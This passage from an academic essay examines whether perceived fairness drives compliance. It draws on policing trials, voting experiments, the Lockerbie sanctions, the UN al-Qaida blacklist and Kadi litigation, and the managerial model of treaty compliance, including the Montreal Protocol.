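In the few studies that followed people over time, Walters and Bolger found no direct link between perceived fairness and later compliance once they took legitimacy into account. They did find an indirect link, in which fairness predicted legitimacy (a coefficient of 0.32) and legitimacy predicted compliance (0.22). Multiplying the two gives 0.07, so even if both links are causal, a large improvement of one standard deviation in how fair people think the police are would raise compliance by only 7 percent of a standard deviation.

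Walters and Bolger see this as support for Tyler's view that fairness builds legitimacy, which produces compliance. But the order may be partly reversed. In an earlier study of 1,142 young men with long records of delinquency, Walters found that their belief in the law's legitimacy at 18 predicted how fairly they thought the authorities treated them at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict belief in legitimacy at 19. Walters suspected that the legitimacy questions were instead measuring hostility to authority, a fairly stable trait. A hostile young man would call the police unfair, deny their right to give orders and break the law, regardless of what any particular officer had done.

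The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that nobody had shown that fair policing makes people more law-abiding. After reviewing newer studies, they reached much the same conclusion in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). Tyler took them to be objecting to a lack of randomised experiments, but they reply that their objection is more basic. They argue that family, community and history shape people's views of the law over a lifetime, so one courteous traffic stop is unlikely to change those views much. They also doubt that fair policing can do much to reduce robbery or assault, because nearly everyone already accepts that the law is right to forbid them.

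Nagin and Telep's argument is a strong reason not to expect much from a single encounter, but a weaker reason to doubt the effect of a lasting change in how a police force behaves, since a lifetime's experience of the police is made up of encounters. They see encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing with elements of procedural fairness improves residents' views of the police.

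Randomised trials can separate the effect of how people are treated from the effect of their temperament. Lorraine Mazerolle and her colleagues ran a trial at 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia. At half of them, officers followed a script that included explaining themselves and inviting drivers' views. Drivers who heard the script thought the police were fairer. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers' trust in the police and satisfaction with the stop fell relative to those of drivers at the control sites.

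*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (David Weisburd and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger American trial that measured crime. It randomly divided 120 high-crime street locations in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, between officers who had taken an intensive course in procedural fairness and officers who had not. The trained officers behaved more respectfully and made far fewer arrests, and recorded crime at their locations fell by 14 percent relative to the others. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but they did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate.

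This result is encouraging for police training but a problem for the theory, because crime fell without the rise in legitimacy that was supposed to reduce it. An earlier review by Mazerolle and her colleagues, *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, found a similar pattern. As Walters and Bolger summarise it, police programmes improved compliance and cooperation but did not increase legitimacy. A programme needed only one ingredient of fair dialogue to be included in the review, so some of the benefit may have come from other things the police were doing. Surveys may also measure legitimacy badly, or respectful officers may simply provoke fewer fights. In either case, the trials do not prove that fair treatment leads people to obey by making them see the police as legitimate.

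A polite hearing can make people accept a decision they would have been right to resist. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics for winning compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work.

### Choosing a rule or having it imposed

Economists have tested a related idea by letting groups vote on a rule and then watching how people behave when money is at stake. This method avoids the circularity in the surveys.

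*Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006) used a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. Suppose that three players have 20 points each, and every point in the fund pays half a point to each of them. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 30. But a player who gives nothing ends up with 10 more than by giving everything, whatever the others do. A fine of 14 for giving nothing would more than cancel that gain, while a fine of 4 would still leave a gain of 6.

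In an experiment, Tyran and Feld compared severe penalties, mild ones that left cheating profitable, and no penalties. In the first version of their paper, they report that severe penalties stopped free-riding almost completely. Mild penalties failed when the experimenters imposed them, but compliance was much better when the players had voted for the same penalties themselves. Voting for the rule led players to expect others to cooperate, and people tended to obey when they expected many others to do so.

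A group that votes for a penalty may contain more cooperative people, who would have behaved better even if someone had imposed the rule on them. Kamei (2023), in *Free riding, democracy, and sacrifice in the workplace*, counts Tyran and Feld's experiment among those that separate the effect of voting from this selection effect. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, disagree, and they designed an experiment to address the selection effect.

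Researchers recruited 276 Brown University students and put them in groups of four. In each round, the computer paired students within a group to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. If only one defected, that player earned 60 and the other earned 10. A player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the partner did, and by the tenth round only 7 percent of choices were cooperative.

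The students then voted on whether to cut the reward for defecting against a cooperative partner from 60 points to 48, in effect a fine of 12 points. Their screens never mentioned fines or laws. The computer randomly selected whether each group's votes would count. If they were not counted, it also selected at random whether to impose the fine. Everyone learned whether their votes had counted. Since all the students had voted, Dal Bó and colleagues could compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, and who differed only in whether the fine came from their group's vote or from the computer.

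| Cooperation in the next round, with the fine in force | Group's votes decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Students who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Students who voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

Adopting the fine by vote raised cooperation among its supporters by 24 percentage points. Overall, cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that voted the fine in than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 of those points to the mix of people in the groups, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it.

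A successful vote may increase cooperation by showing people that others in their group are cooperative. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions with 148 students, telling them whether at least two or at most two members of their group had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine on supporters who knew that at least two people wanted it, 62.5 percent cooperated, well below the 82 percent in groups that had chosen it. Information about the votes could explain only about a fifth of the effect.

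The psychology of fair procedures largely concerns why losers accept decisions, and the students who voted against the fine are a problem for it. In the first round after the vote, supporters of the fine cooperated more if their group had chosen it than if the computer had imposed it, but opponents did not. Only 17 opponents were in groups that chose the fine, too few to rule out a modest effect. Opponents did cooperate more under a chosen fine a few rounds later, partly because they were meeting cooperative supporters, but the difference then faded.

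Another weakness of the comparison is that students whose votes the computer ignored may have resented it, which could have lowered cooperation in their groups. Some of the 24 points might then reflect the harm of overriding people rather than the benefit of consulting them.

### What happened when researchers tried again

*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) shows how to run such experiments without asking the comparison group to vote. In the Brown groups that chose the fine, 75 percent of members had voted for it, compared with 53 percent of students overall. The unadjusted gap in cooperation between chosen and imposed fines was 22 points. Weighting supporters and opponents by their shares of all students reduced the gap to 13 points, which was still statistically significant. This confirms the earlier result by another method, but it is not independent evidence because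 nearly all the data were the same.

The independent evidence, from an experiment with 216 students at the University of York, did not show that voting on a pay scheme improved performance. Students had 20 minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, for either a flat £8 or a piece rate of 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on which scheme to use, and a computer chose for the others. Students on the piece rate got about 48 answers right when their group had voted for it and 41 when the computer had picked it, but those who voted for the piece rate were also better at the task. After correcting for this, the gap shrank from 6.8 answers to 3.5, too small to distinguish from chance. The journal version, *The democracy effect* (2024), reports the same two results.

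Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei suggest that voting matters only when people's rewards depend on one another. A student doing sums for piece-rate pay has no reason to care what the rest of the group does. In the Brown experiment, the best choice depended on the partner, because even with the fine, cooperating earned more only if the partner was at least about 94 percent likely to cooperate too. Consistent with this, an earlier workplace experiment by other researchers found that voting raised effort when workers' pay depended on each other's performance. Kamei likewise describes the benefit of voting as large in cooperation games and weak in experiments with real work.

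This explanation is plausible and agrees with what Tyran and Feld found about expectations, though the experiments differed in other ways, including the task and group size. If it is right, choosing a rule together works more by giving people reason to rely on each other than by making them feel obliged. A vote could give them that reason even without revealing how anyone voted, if it establishes cooperation as the group's norm.

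### From people to governments

Dal Bó and colleagues thought their results might apply to villages, firms and university departments, but they were unsure about states or nations. Their students played for about $25 and acted on the vote within minutes. A government may have to carry out a treaty decades after signing it, under leaders who did not negotiate it and may have campaigned against it. Such a leader is more like a student who voted against the fine than one who voted for it.

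Koh's objection to Franck applies here too, since the people in a government do not share a single experience of being heard. A diplomat may be impressed by how courteously the chair treated small countries, while the finance ministry that has to pay for the agreement sees only the cost. None of these studies examines how an impression of fairness might pass through an organisation to the people who decide whether to comply, which is a separate question from whether fairness influences individuals.

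Governments' reactions are harder to interpret than individuals' because governments have strategic interests. A motorist gains little by saying in a survey that the police were unfair, but a government can use the same complaint to win concessions or excuse a violation it had already planned. Governments can also hire experts to forecast an agreement's consequences. If van den Bos and his colleagues are right that people rely on procedure when they lack better information, a well-informed government should rely on it less, at least where the consequences are easy to forecast.

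The setting also differs, because a courteous police officer can still make an arrest. Even the best policing trials therefore show only what fairness adds when force is available. Tyran and Feld's mild penalties are closer to the usual position of states. Their result about expectations applies most directly, since a government can care whether others will keep their side of a bargain without feeling respected. But the players in these games were bound by a majority vote, while a state can usually refuse to join a treaty. The nearest match to an outvoted player is a state that loses a vote in a body whose decisions bind all its members, such as the Security Council.

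## How states act on a sense of unfairness

The Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions, including the great majority that have no seat on the Council. A state does not take offence as a person would, so a belief that such an order is unfair changes what the state does only if it is held by people who can act on it, such as the officials who carry out the order or the judges who review it.

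### From belief to conduct

Hurd argues that a government that has internalised a rule takes it for granted and pursues its aims within it. The same sense of legitimacy can also lead to disobedience when a particular law conflicts with it. For example, officials who believe that a trial should come before punishment have a reason to resist an order to punish first. Hurd also expects coercion to cause resentment, which makes those who gave in to force less likely to comply without it. An unfair penalty may therefore reduce later compliance even if it works at first.

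Koh's theory of transnational legal process concerns what happens inside the state. Someone, such as another government, a company or a campaign group, starts a dispute about a rule. The dispute forces officials or judges to interpret the rule, and the interpretation that prevails enters statutes, court rulings and the routines of ministries. After this has happened enough times, a leader who wants to break the rule has to overcome opposition from the government's own lawyers.

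The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have let it test defences in space. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected the new reading, several of the treaty's negotiators spoke against it, and Congress refused to pay for tests that violated the old reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to the old reading in 1993. But many opponents of the new reading also disliked the missile defence programme, so they gave up nothing they wanted by defending the treaty. Years of argument had made the treaty hard to break but had not made it harder to leave, and the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

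The legal scholars Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope argue in *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2010) that states continue to feel obliged to follow a rule only while they share a practice of treating it as law. They take eight tests of good law from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Rules should be general, public, clear, stable, consistent with one another and possible to follow, they should not punish conduct that predates them, and officials should follow them. The last test matters most for enforcement. If the body that punishes violations ignores its own standards, Brunnée and Toope would expect other states to feel less bound by them.

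Their theory risks the same circularity as Franck's account of ultimate rules, but researchers can avoid it by applying Fuller's tests before they look at how states behave.

Both theories describe changes that usually take years. Courts can act faster, because a judge who finds a measure unfair can stop officials from applying it. A government with no useful court to turn to can look for allies instead, because defying the Security Council looks less like lawbreaking and more like disagreement when many states do it together.

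### The Lockerbie sanctions

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyan agents in November 1991. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand the men over for trial, disclose what it knew about the bombing, accept responsibility for its officials' actions and pay compensation. France, which blamed Libya for the bombing of a French airliner in 1989, joined them in demanding that Libya give up terrorism.

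Hurd (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism*, recounts that the three governments wanted the Security Council to back their demands unanimously, so they waited from December 1991 until January 1992, when Cuba's and Yemen's terms on the Council had ended. Yemen then asked to speak as a guest and made much the same case as Libya. The Council passed Resolution 731 unanimously, and American diplomats cited the vote as the view of the international community.

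Ten weeks later, the Council passed Resolution 748, with five members abstaining. The resolution banned flights to and from Libya, prohibited arms sales and required states to reduce the size of Libyan diplomatic missions. Resolution 883 of November 1993 froze some Libyan assets abroad and stopped sales of some oil equipment. The Council did not restrict oil exports, although crude oil had earned 85 percent of Libya's export income in 1991. Several European countries depended on that oil, and Italy bought about a quarter of its oil imports from Libya.

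Libya did not deny the Council's authority. It argued that by punishing a country before any court had heard the evidence, the Council was violating principles of fair procedure that its own members professed. Libya relied on the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against aircraft. The convention requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to either extradite the person or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Disputes about the treaty go to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. Libya said it was investigating the two men itself, and it took the United States and Britain to the Court.

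The argument had an obvious flaw, since a Libyan investigation of Libyan agents would hardly have been impartial. In April 1992 the Court refused to order a halt to the sanctions, because states' duties under the UN Charter override their duties under other treaties. In February 1998, however, the Court rejected American and British objections and agreed to hear the case. The two governments could have boycotted the proceedings, but Hurd thinks a boycott would have contradicted their own talk of fair procedure.

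### How African states withdrew their support

At first most states observed the sanctions, including some that might have been expected to sympathise with Libya. Hurd attributes this partly to the Council's proper procedure in adopting them and partly to pressure from the sponsors. Libya's total exports fell by 11 percent in 1992 and 24 percent in 1993, even though the sanctions did not cover oil sales.

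African governments took five years to move from asking for relief from the sanctions on Libya to threatening to defy them. At a summit in June 1993, the Organization of African Unity (OAU), to which nearly all African states belonged, urged the UN Security Council to reconsider the sanctions, as the energy newsletter MEES reported in *OAU Summit Calls For Lifting Of Sanctions Against Libya* (1993). In February 1996, the OAU deplored the Council's decision to keep the sanctions despite Libya's "flexibility" (Organization of African Unity, 1996). The OAU's heads of state threatened to stop complying when they met in Burkina Faso in June 1998.

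Hurd summarises the OAU's decision as approval for members to ignore the flight ban from September. The text, which Libya's ambassador sent to the Council in *Letter dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Dorda, 1998), covered all the sanctions but set a condition. OAU members would stop observing them in September if the United States and Britain had not accepted a trial in a neutral country by July, when the Council was due to review the sanctions. Members would stop observing them immediately for religious duties, humanitarian emergencies and official OAU business.

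One of the OAU's reasons was the economic and human losses that the sanctions had caused in Libya and other African countries. It also cited three procedural provisions of the UN Charter. The first requires parties to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on it, the second requires them to seek a peaceful settlement first, and the third provides that legal disputes should generally go to the International Court of Justice. The abstention argument was legally weak because the requirement applies to the Council's recommendations for settling disputes peacefully, while the Council had imposed the sanctions under its separate power to enforce peace. These procedural arguments still fit Franck's idea of adherence, because the heads of state objected that the Council had broken the higher rules about how to impose sanctions.

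Some leaders had already begun to test the flight ban. Libya flew pilgrims to Mecca in 1995, occasional flights went to Egypt in 1996, and two Italian planes reportedly landed in Libya in April 1998. In July three African leaders flew in, among them President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who had just hosted the OAU summit. Diplomats on the Council's sanctions committee said he had no permission, according to MEES's *Libya Urges Arabs To Defy Embargo* (1998).

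On 24 August 1998 the United States and Britain offered a compromise: Scottish judges would try the two Lockerbie suspects under Scottish law, but without a jury and at a disused military base in the Netherlands. Libya had proposed a similar trial in full-page newspaper advertisements in December 1994, but an American official ruled out any alternative venue at the time. In their letter announcing the offer, the two governments noted that the Organization of African Unity and the Arab League had endorsed the approach. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended the sanctions. The judges convicted one man and acquitted the other in 2001.

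### Did unfairness or fatigue break the sanctions?

In Hurd's account, Libya's arguments encouraged sympathetic states to break the sanctions. These violations then pushed the United States and Britain into a compromise they had refused, since they did not want the Council to keep defending sanctions that states were not following.

There is good evidence for the second step. The trial that the sponsors accepted in 1998 was close to the one they had rejected in 1994, so a better offer from Libya cannot explain the change. Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, later recalled realising that the sanctions would lose all legitimacy unless someone found a way forward. But Hurd somewhat overstates the role of the flights. He lists planes from Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic that landed in September 1998, after the sponsors had made their offer. Before August the sponsors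 had faced only scattered violations and the OAU's deadline, so the prospect of mass defection probably mattered more than the defections themselves. Britain had also elected a new government in May 1997, and Hurd says it was the more willing of the two sponsors to compromise.

The first step is harder to establish. Hurd acknowledges that the countries that broke the ban were mostly small, undemocratic African states with their own reasons to side with Libya. Gambia's flight was reportedly a thank-you to Libya for paying its overdue UN contributions. Hurd claims that Libya's legal case made defection less damaging for such governments. Suppose a government puts the benefit of friendship with Libya at 3 and the harm from angering Washington at 5. It will not send a plane. If a respectable legal argument and the company of other African states reduce that harm to 2, it will send one, even if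 its opinion of the sanctions has not changed.

Governments could therefore use Libya's argument as political cover without believing it, but only if somebody took it seriously. Hurd thinks the liberal democracies did, because they saw themselves as defenders of fair trials and international law. That is plausible, but his evidence is mainly public statements and the sponsors' change of policy, which do not show whether Western officials had any doubts about the sanctions or only feared that others did.

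The main rival explanation is "sanctions fatigue", an idea Hurd takes from the foreign policy scholar Richard Haass, among others. On this view, all sanctions decay, because public anger fades, officials turn to other problems and governments want their trade back. The Libyan sanctions would therefore have decayed even if Libya had never mentioned due process.

Commercial interest explains the design of these sanctions better than their collapse. European oil companies had little to gain from breaking them, since the Council had exempted their main business from the start. Italy may be an exception, as its large trade with Libya gave it a motive to test the flight ban. Governments that break sanctions for profit usually do it quietly, but the African leaders publicised their flights, which carried no significant prohibited cargo as far as anyone knew. Libya hid its own smuggling but advertised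 other countries' disrespect for the sanctions. It even described a visit by Egypt's president as a violation, although the Council had approved the trip.

Fatigue is harder to rule out as an explanation of the timing. Hurd replies that Libya's arguments, rather than fatigue, made the sanctions more difficult to maintain, but he does not compare Libya with a country that was under sanctions for about as long and had no complaint about procedure. South Africa offers a rough comparison. The Council imposed an arms embargo on its apartheid government in 1977 and kept it until 1994, and in the mid-1980s the United States and several European countries added their own economic sanctions. Support for sanctions grew over time, so it does not inevitably fade. But repression in South Africa was also getting worse in those years, which gave other governments new reasons to act.

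Some scholars think the sponsors simply won. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001), in *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions*, count Libya among the five of fourteen cases in which UN sanctions were at least partly effective. They call the sanctions a central factor in the negotiations that brought the suspects to trial. Hurd replies that Libya gained several years, a written assurance that the trial would not reach higher in the regime, and prestige in Africa for resisting so long.

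These accounts are compatible. Sanctions gave Libya a reason to seek a deal, and by 1994 it was already offering a trial before Scottish judges. The loss of African support better explains why the sponsors gave way on where to hold the trial. The apparent unfairness of the sanctions weakened the commitment of the other states, which the Council relies on to apply them, but did not make the sanctions less painful for Libya.

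### A blacklist without a hearing

In 1999 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban, and it later extended them to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida and their associates. A committee with the same fifteen members as the Council kept a list of names. Any government could propose a name, and if no committee member objected, every country had to freeze that person's assets. The committee held no hearings and did not show the people listed the evidence against them.

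Some people got off the list because their governments had influence. In November 2001 the committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin who had links to the money transfer network Al Barakaat. Sweden took up their case, and the committee removed two of them the following year. Someone whose own government did not care, or had proposed the listing, had nobody to take up their case.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, appeared on the list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets within days. He denied supporting terrorism and sued in the EU's courts. The lower court dismissed his case in 2005, ruling that it could review the Council's decisions only for breaches of the most fundamental rules of international law. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008.

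The judges avoided a direct clash with the Security Council by reviewing only the EU regulation that implemented the listing. They held that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. They annulled the regulation as it applied to him and to a Swedish Al Barakaat foundation, but kept it in force for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and relisted him in November. He sued again and won in 2010, although the freeze stayed in place during the appeal. The UN committee removed him from its list in October 2012, and the EU then did the same. The European Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in July 2013.

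The EU kept Kadi's assets frozen for as long as the UN required it. A researcher who counted only frozen accounts would have recorded perfect compliance over five years in which European judges twice found the listing unlawful. But the Security Council faced the prospect that a large group of rich countries would soon be legally unable to obey it.

Judges elsewhere had similar objections. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared the situation of Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian on the UN list who was stranded in Sudan, to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, and ordered the government to bring him home. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down part of a British order that applied the UN list, because Parliament had not clearly authorised ministers to freeze people's assets without giving them an effective way to challenge the decision. These courts could not take names off the UN's list, but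 they could make it harder for governments to enforce the sanctions that followed from it.

### Was the European court defending itself?

The European Court of Justice had reasons of its own to rule for Kadi. For decades it had held that EU law is a legal order separate from both national and international law, with itself as the final judge. If it had declared the Security Council beyond review, it would have given up some of that authority. It also had to worry about national courts, because Germany's Constitutional Court had said it would leave the protection of basic rights to the EU only while the EU protected them adequately. The legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca criticised the 2008 judgment for stressing the independence of EU law and engaging so little with international law.

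If the court mainly objected to the lack of a hearing, a fair enough procedure at the UN should have ended its insistence on reviewing UN listings, but not if it mainly wanted to protect its own authority. Before the judgment, Miguel Poiares Maduro, one of the court's legal advisers, leaned toward the view that a fair UN procedure could be enough, suggesting that an independent UN tribunal might have relieved the EU of the duty to provide its own review. The court never had to decide this, because the UN never set up such a tribunal. In 2013 the court still insisted on full review, after the UN had improved its procedure considerably. This may have been self-assertion, but a judge who cared only about fairness might have done the same, because the improved procedure still fell short of a court.

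The Canadian and British rulings weaken the idea that self-assertion was the only motive. Those courts had no separate European legal order to protect, yet the lack of an effective way to challenge a listing troubled them too. Each also had institutional concerns, such as the British judges' wish to keep ministers within the powers Parliament had given them. Those concerns varied by country, but the courts shared the complaint about procedure.

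The court's motive also made little difference to the Council's options for responding to the judgment. No UN reform could have satisfied a court that merely wanted the last word. The Council chose to change the procedure, which could answer judges who objected to secret evidence and the lack of a hearing, and could help governments defend the listings in court.

### The Ombudsperson

Reform had begun before the 2008 judgment. World leaders called for fair and clear listing procedures at a UN summit in 2005, and a group of mostly European governments pressed for an independent review panel. The Council made it easier to ask for removal from the list in 2006, and in June 2008 it told the committee to publish a summary of its reasons for each listing. The judgment cannot have caused those steps, but the larger changes came after it, in 2009 and 2011.

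| Period | How a listed person could ask for removal | What removal required |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2006 | Through a government willing to raise the case | Agreement of all fifteen committee members |
| From 2006 | Directly to a UN office, the focal point, which passed the request on | Agreement of all fifteen |
| From 2009 | To an Ombudsperson, who investigated and reported on the arguments | Agreement of all fifteen |
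| From 2011 | To an Ombudsperson, who could also recommend removal | A recommendation to remove took effect after 60 days unless all fifteen voted to keep the name or a member took the case to the Council |

The 2011 change gave the office most of its power. Before then, a single government could keep someone on the list by withholding its agreement. Now, once the Ombudsperson has recommended removal, a government must either persuade all the others to keep the name or openly take the dispute to the Council. No government had overturned a recommendation in either way by the time the first Ombudsperson, the Canadian lawyer Kimberly Prost, left office in 2015.

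The timing suggests that the courts influenced these changes. The Council created the office fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment, and took note of legal challenges to the sanctions when it did so. In 2010 the EU's lower court said that the new office was no substitute for judicial review, and nine months later the Council strengthened it. But several of the governments asking for reform had wanted it for years, so the judgments probably did more to increase those governments' leverage than to change anyone's mind about fairness.

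The Ombudsperson is still not a judge. Governments can withhold secret evidence, and the committee can reject a recommendation. The mandate is also temporary, though the Council has repeatedly renewed it, and it currently expires in June 2027 (Security Council Report, *S/RES/2734*). Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, took up the post in 2022 (European Sanctions, *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed*, 2022).

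The caseload is small but steady. By December 2021 the office had accepted 99 petitions and sent the committee 93 full reports (United Nations, 2021). It accepted four between September 2023 and March 2024 (United Nations, 2024), which is close to its average pace since 2010.

The United Nations lets people petition the Ombudsperson only about the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. People on its other sanctions lists must still go through the focal point, and they can come off only if every member of the relevant committee agrees. The Security Council strengthened the focal point in 2024 but did not extend the Ombudsperson's role to those lists. This difference suggests that the Council was responding mainly to the courts, since most of the lawsuits that threatened enforcement concerned the al-Qaida list. A general belief in fair hearings would have given it little reason to treat the lists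 so differently.

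## The managerial model of compliance

The Lockerbie and al-Qaida sanctions lost support partly because other governments and judges thought them unfair. Abram Chayes, who taught law at Harvard, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, raised a more general objection to penalties. They argue that most states that fail to comply with a treaty never decided to break it, so punishing them doesn't address the cause. They made this argument in *On Compliance* and developed it in a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). Scholars call it the managerial model because it treats noncompliance as a problem to manage.

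### Why states tend to comply

One reason to expect compliance is that bureaucracies habitually follow existing rules. This habit also affects how officials argue. Those who dislike a treaty usually dispute what its words mean, because an open breach is much harder to justify.

Treaties also tend to suit the states that sign them, partly because negotiations usually last long enough for governments to work out what they want. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department had to clear its position with nine other departments and agencies, including NASA and the budget office. Chayes and Chayes think this process can change a government's view of its own interests. The officials who negotiate a treaty often administer it afterwards, and they find it embarrassing to break rules they helped write.

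Finally, officials accept that treaties create obligations. The main evidence is how carefully governments draft them, since they would not spend years narrowing clauses they planned to ignore. But a government that feared only retaliation would be just as careful, because its partners would use those clauses to decide when to retaliate.

The argument from interests has limits, as Chayes and Chayes partly concede. A state that gave up a lot in negotiations may later want to escape the treaty. A treaty that suits every state that signs it may also demand little of them, which is the main objection from supporters of the enforcement model.

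### Why states fall short

Chayes and Chayes accept that governments sometimes break treaties deliberately, and that some join human rights treaties with little intention of carrying them out. They think ambiguous text, limited capacity and slow social and economic change are more common causes of noncompliance.

Franck worried that vague rules give governments excuses, while Chayes and Chayes stress that people can honestly disagree about what a rule means. For example, the 1947 trade agreement banned import quotas, but when American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competitors, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily". The United States imposed no quota, but the producers could guess what would happen if they refused. It is not obvious whether this broke the agreement. Longer texts don't always help, because detail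 creates loopholes. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests filled two or three pages, while the START treaty on nuclear arms cuts was the size of a telephone book.

Capacity matters most when a treaty requires a government to change what other people do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. To cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent, it has to regulate power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors, technical staff and money.

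Change also takes time, so a single year's figures can mislead. Many treaties start with weak obligations and tighten them. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research and policy. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by 2000. In 1990 its members agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000.

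Chayes and Chayes describe these causes as defences that a state might plead, but a government that is cheating can also plead poverty or an unclear text. Anyone applying their remedies therefore has to distinguish states that are unable to comply from those that are unwilling.

### Help, persuasion and sanctions

Some remedies match the causes directly. Better procedures for settling disputes deal with ambiguity, and money and technical advice deal with weak capacity. Transparency about what each state is doing makes evasion harder. From 1954, treaties limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tightening the limits achieved little because nobody could see what captains did there. In 1978 the international shipping organisation required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Port officials could easily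 check for the tanks, and compliance was close to 100 percent.

Persuasion, which Chayes and Chayes call "jawboning", connects these remedies. Other members ask a state to explain suspicious conduct, examine its explanation, and help resolve any ambiguity or lack of means it cites. Once the state has no excuses left, it must either comply or openly defy the rule.

Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. After years of argument, it admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar. However, the United States had made settling the issue a condition for progress on future arms agreements, so persuasion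 alone did not produce this result.

*The New Sovereignty* explains why persuasion might work even without such a threat. Few states can now get the trade, security or investment they want outside international organisations and treaties, so they need to remain members in good standing. This plausibly explains why governments dislike isolation, but it relies on self-interest at least as much as on duty.

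Chayes and Chayes do not expect perfect compliance. Drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police seem comfortable with that. A treaty similarly needs only an "acceptable level" of compliance, which depends on how much its members rely on each other and how close the treaty is to collapse. The United States kept the missile treaty in force throughout the Krasnoyarsk dispute. By contrast, when members of the treaty on endangered species banned the ivory trade in 1989, Japan had a legal right to opt out. The United States and several European countries pressed it not to, reacting more strongly than many treaties' members do to a violation, because the ban might not have survived without such a large buyer.

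The idea of an acceptable level of compliance describes diplomacy well but gives researchers no independent standard. Chayes and Chayes say that politics determines what is acceptable, so members' tolerance of a level of compliance cannot show that the treaty is working.

Besides the cost of sanctions, Chayes and Chayes object that only major powers can impose them alone, usually against weaker countries. They call the legitimacy of such sanctions "deeply suspect" in a passage quoted in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). The objection is about equal treatment, since a weak country cannot punish a strong one for the same offence. Sanctions can also bypass the agreed procedure for settling disputes, as American trade sanctions did before the World Trade Organization existed, even though they may have increased compliance with trade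 rules.

Still, sanctions sometimes work. Chayes and Chayes report that Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling only after the United States threatened its trade. Their objection that sanctions lack legitimacy is weaker when all of a treaty's members decide on a penalty together, as they can under the Montreal Protocol.

### The Montreal Protocol's procedure

The Montreal Protocol's members adopted a non-compliance procedure in 1990 and expanded it in 1992. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, describes how it works. A case can begin with a complaint from another member, a report from the treaty's Secretariat, or a state's own admission. A committee of ten countries, roughly balanced between rich and poor, discusses the problem with the state and recommends a response, which the state has no part in drafting or adopting.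 All the members then decide at their annual meeting, where they can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend rights under the treaty, including trade rights.

At first the committee mostly dealt with missing data. In 1993 it asked nine countries to explain why they had not reported their baseline figures. Six came, and five countries supplied the data at the meeting or shortly before. Mauritania sent its data only after the committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to aid, but then did so within days. Victor concludes that discussion works when compliance is fairly easy, and that a "hard" edge makes it more effective.

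### Russia asks for more time

The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in 1988 as an industrialised country, with the same deadlines as the United States. Russia took over these obligations when the Soviet Union broke up, and it accepted stricter ones in January 1992. Later that year the members moved the deadline for ending CFC production and use forward to 1 January 1996, with limited exceptions.

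*Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) traces the case from October 1994, when Russia first warned that it might miss the deadline. In May 1995 it made a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, and it asked for up to five extra years. The committee treated the statement as a self-report by each country and divided it into separate cases. Poland and Bulgaria thought they might still comply in 1996, so the committee left them for later review. It told the other three to produce detailed plans.

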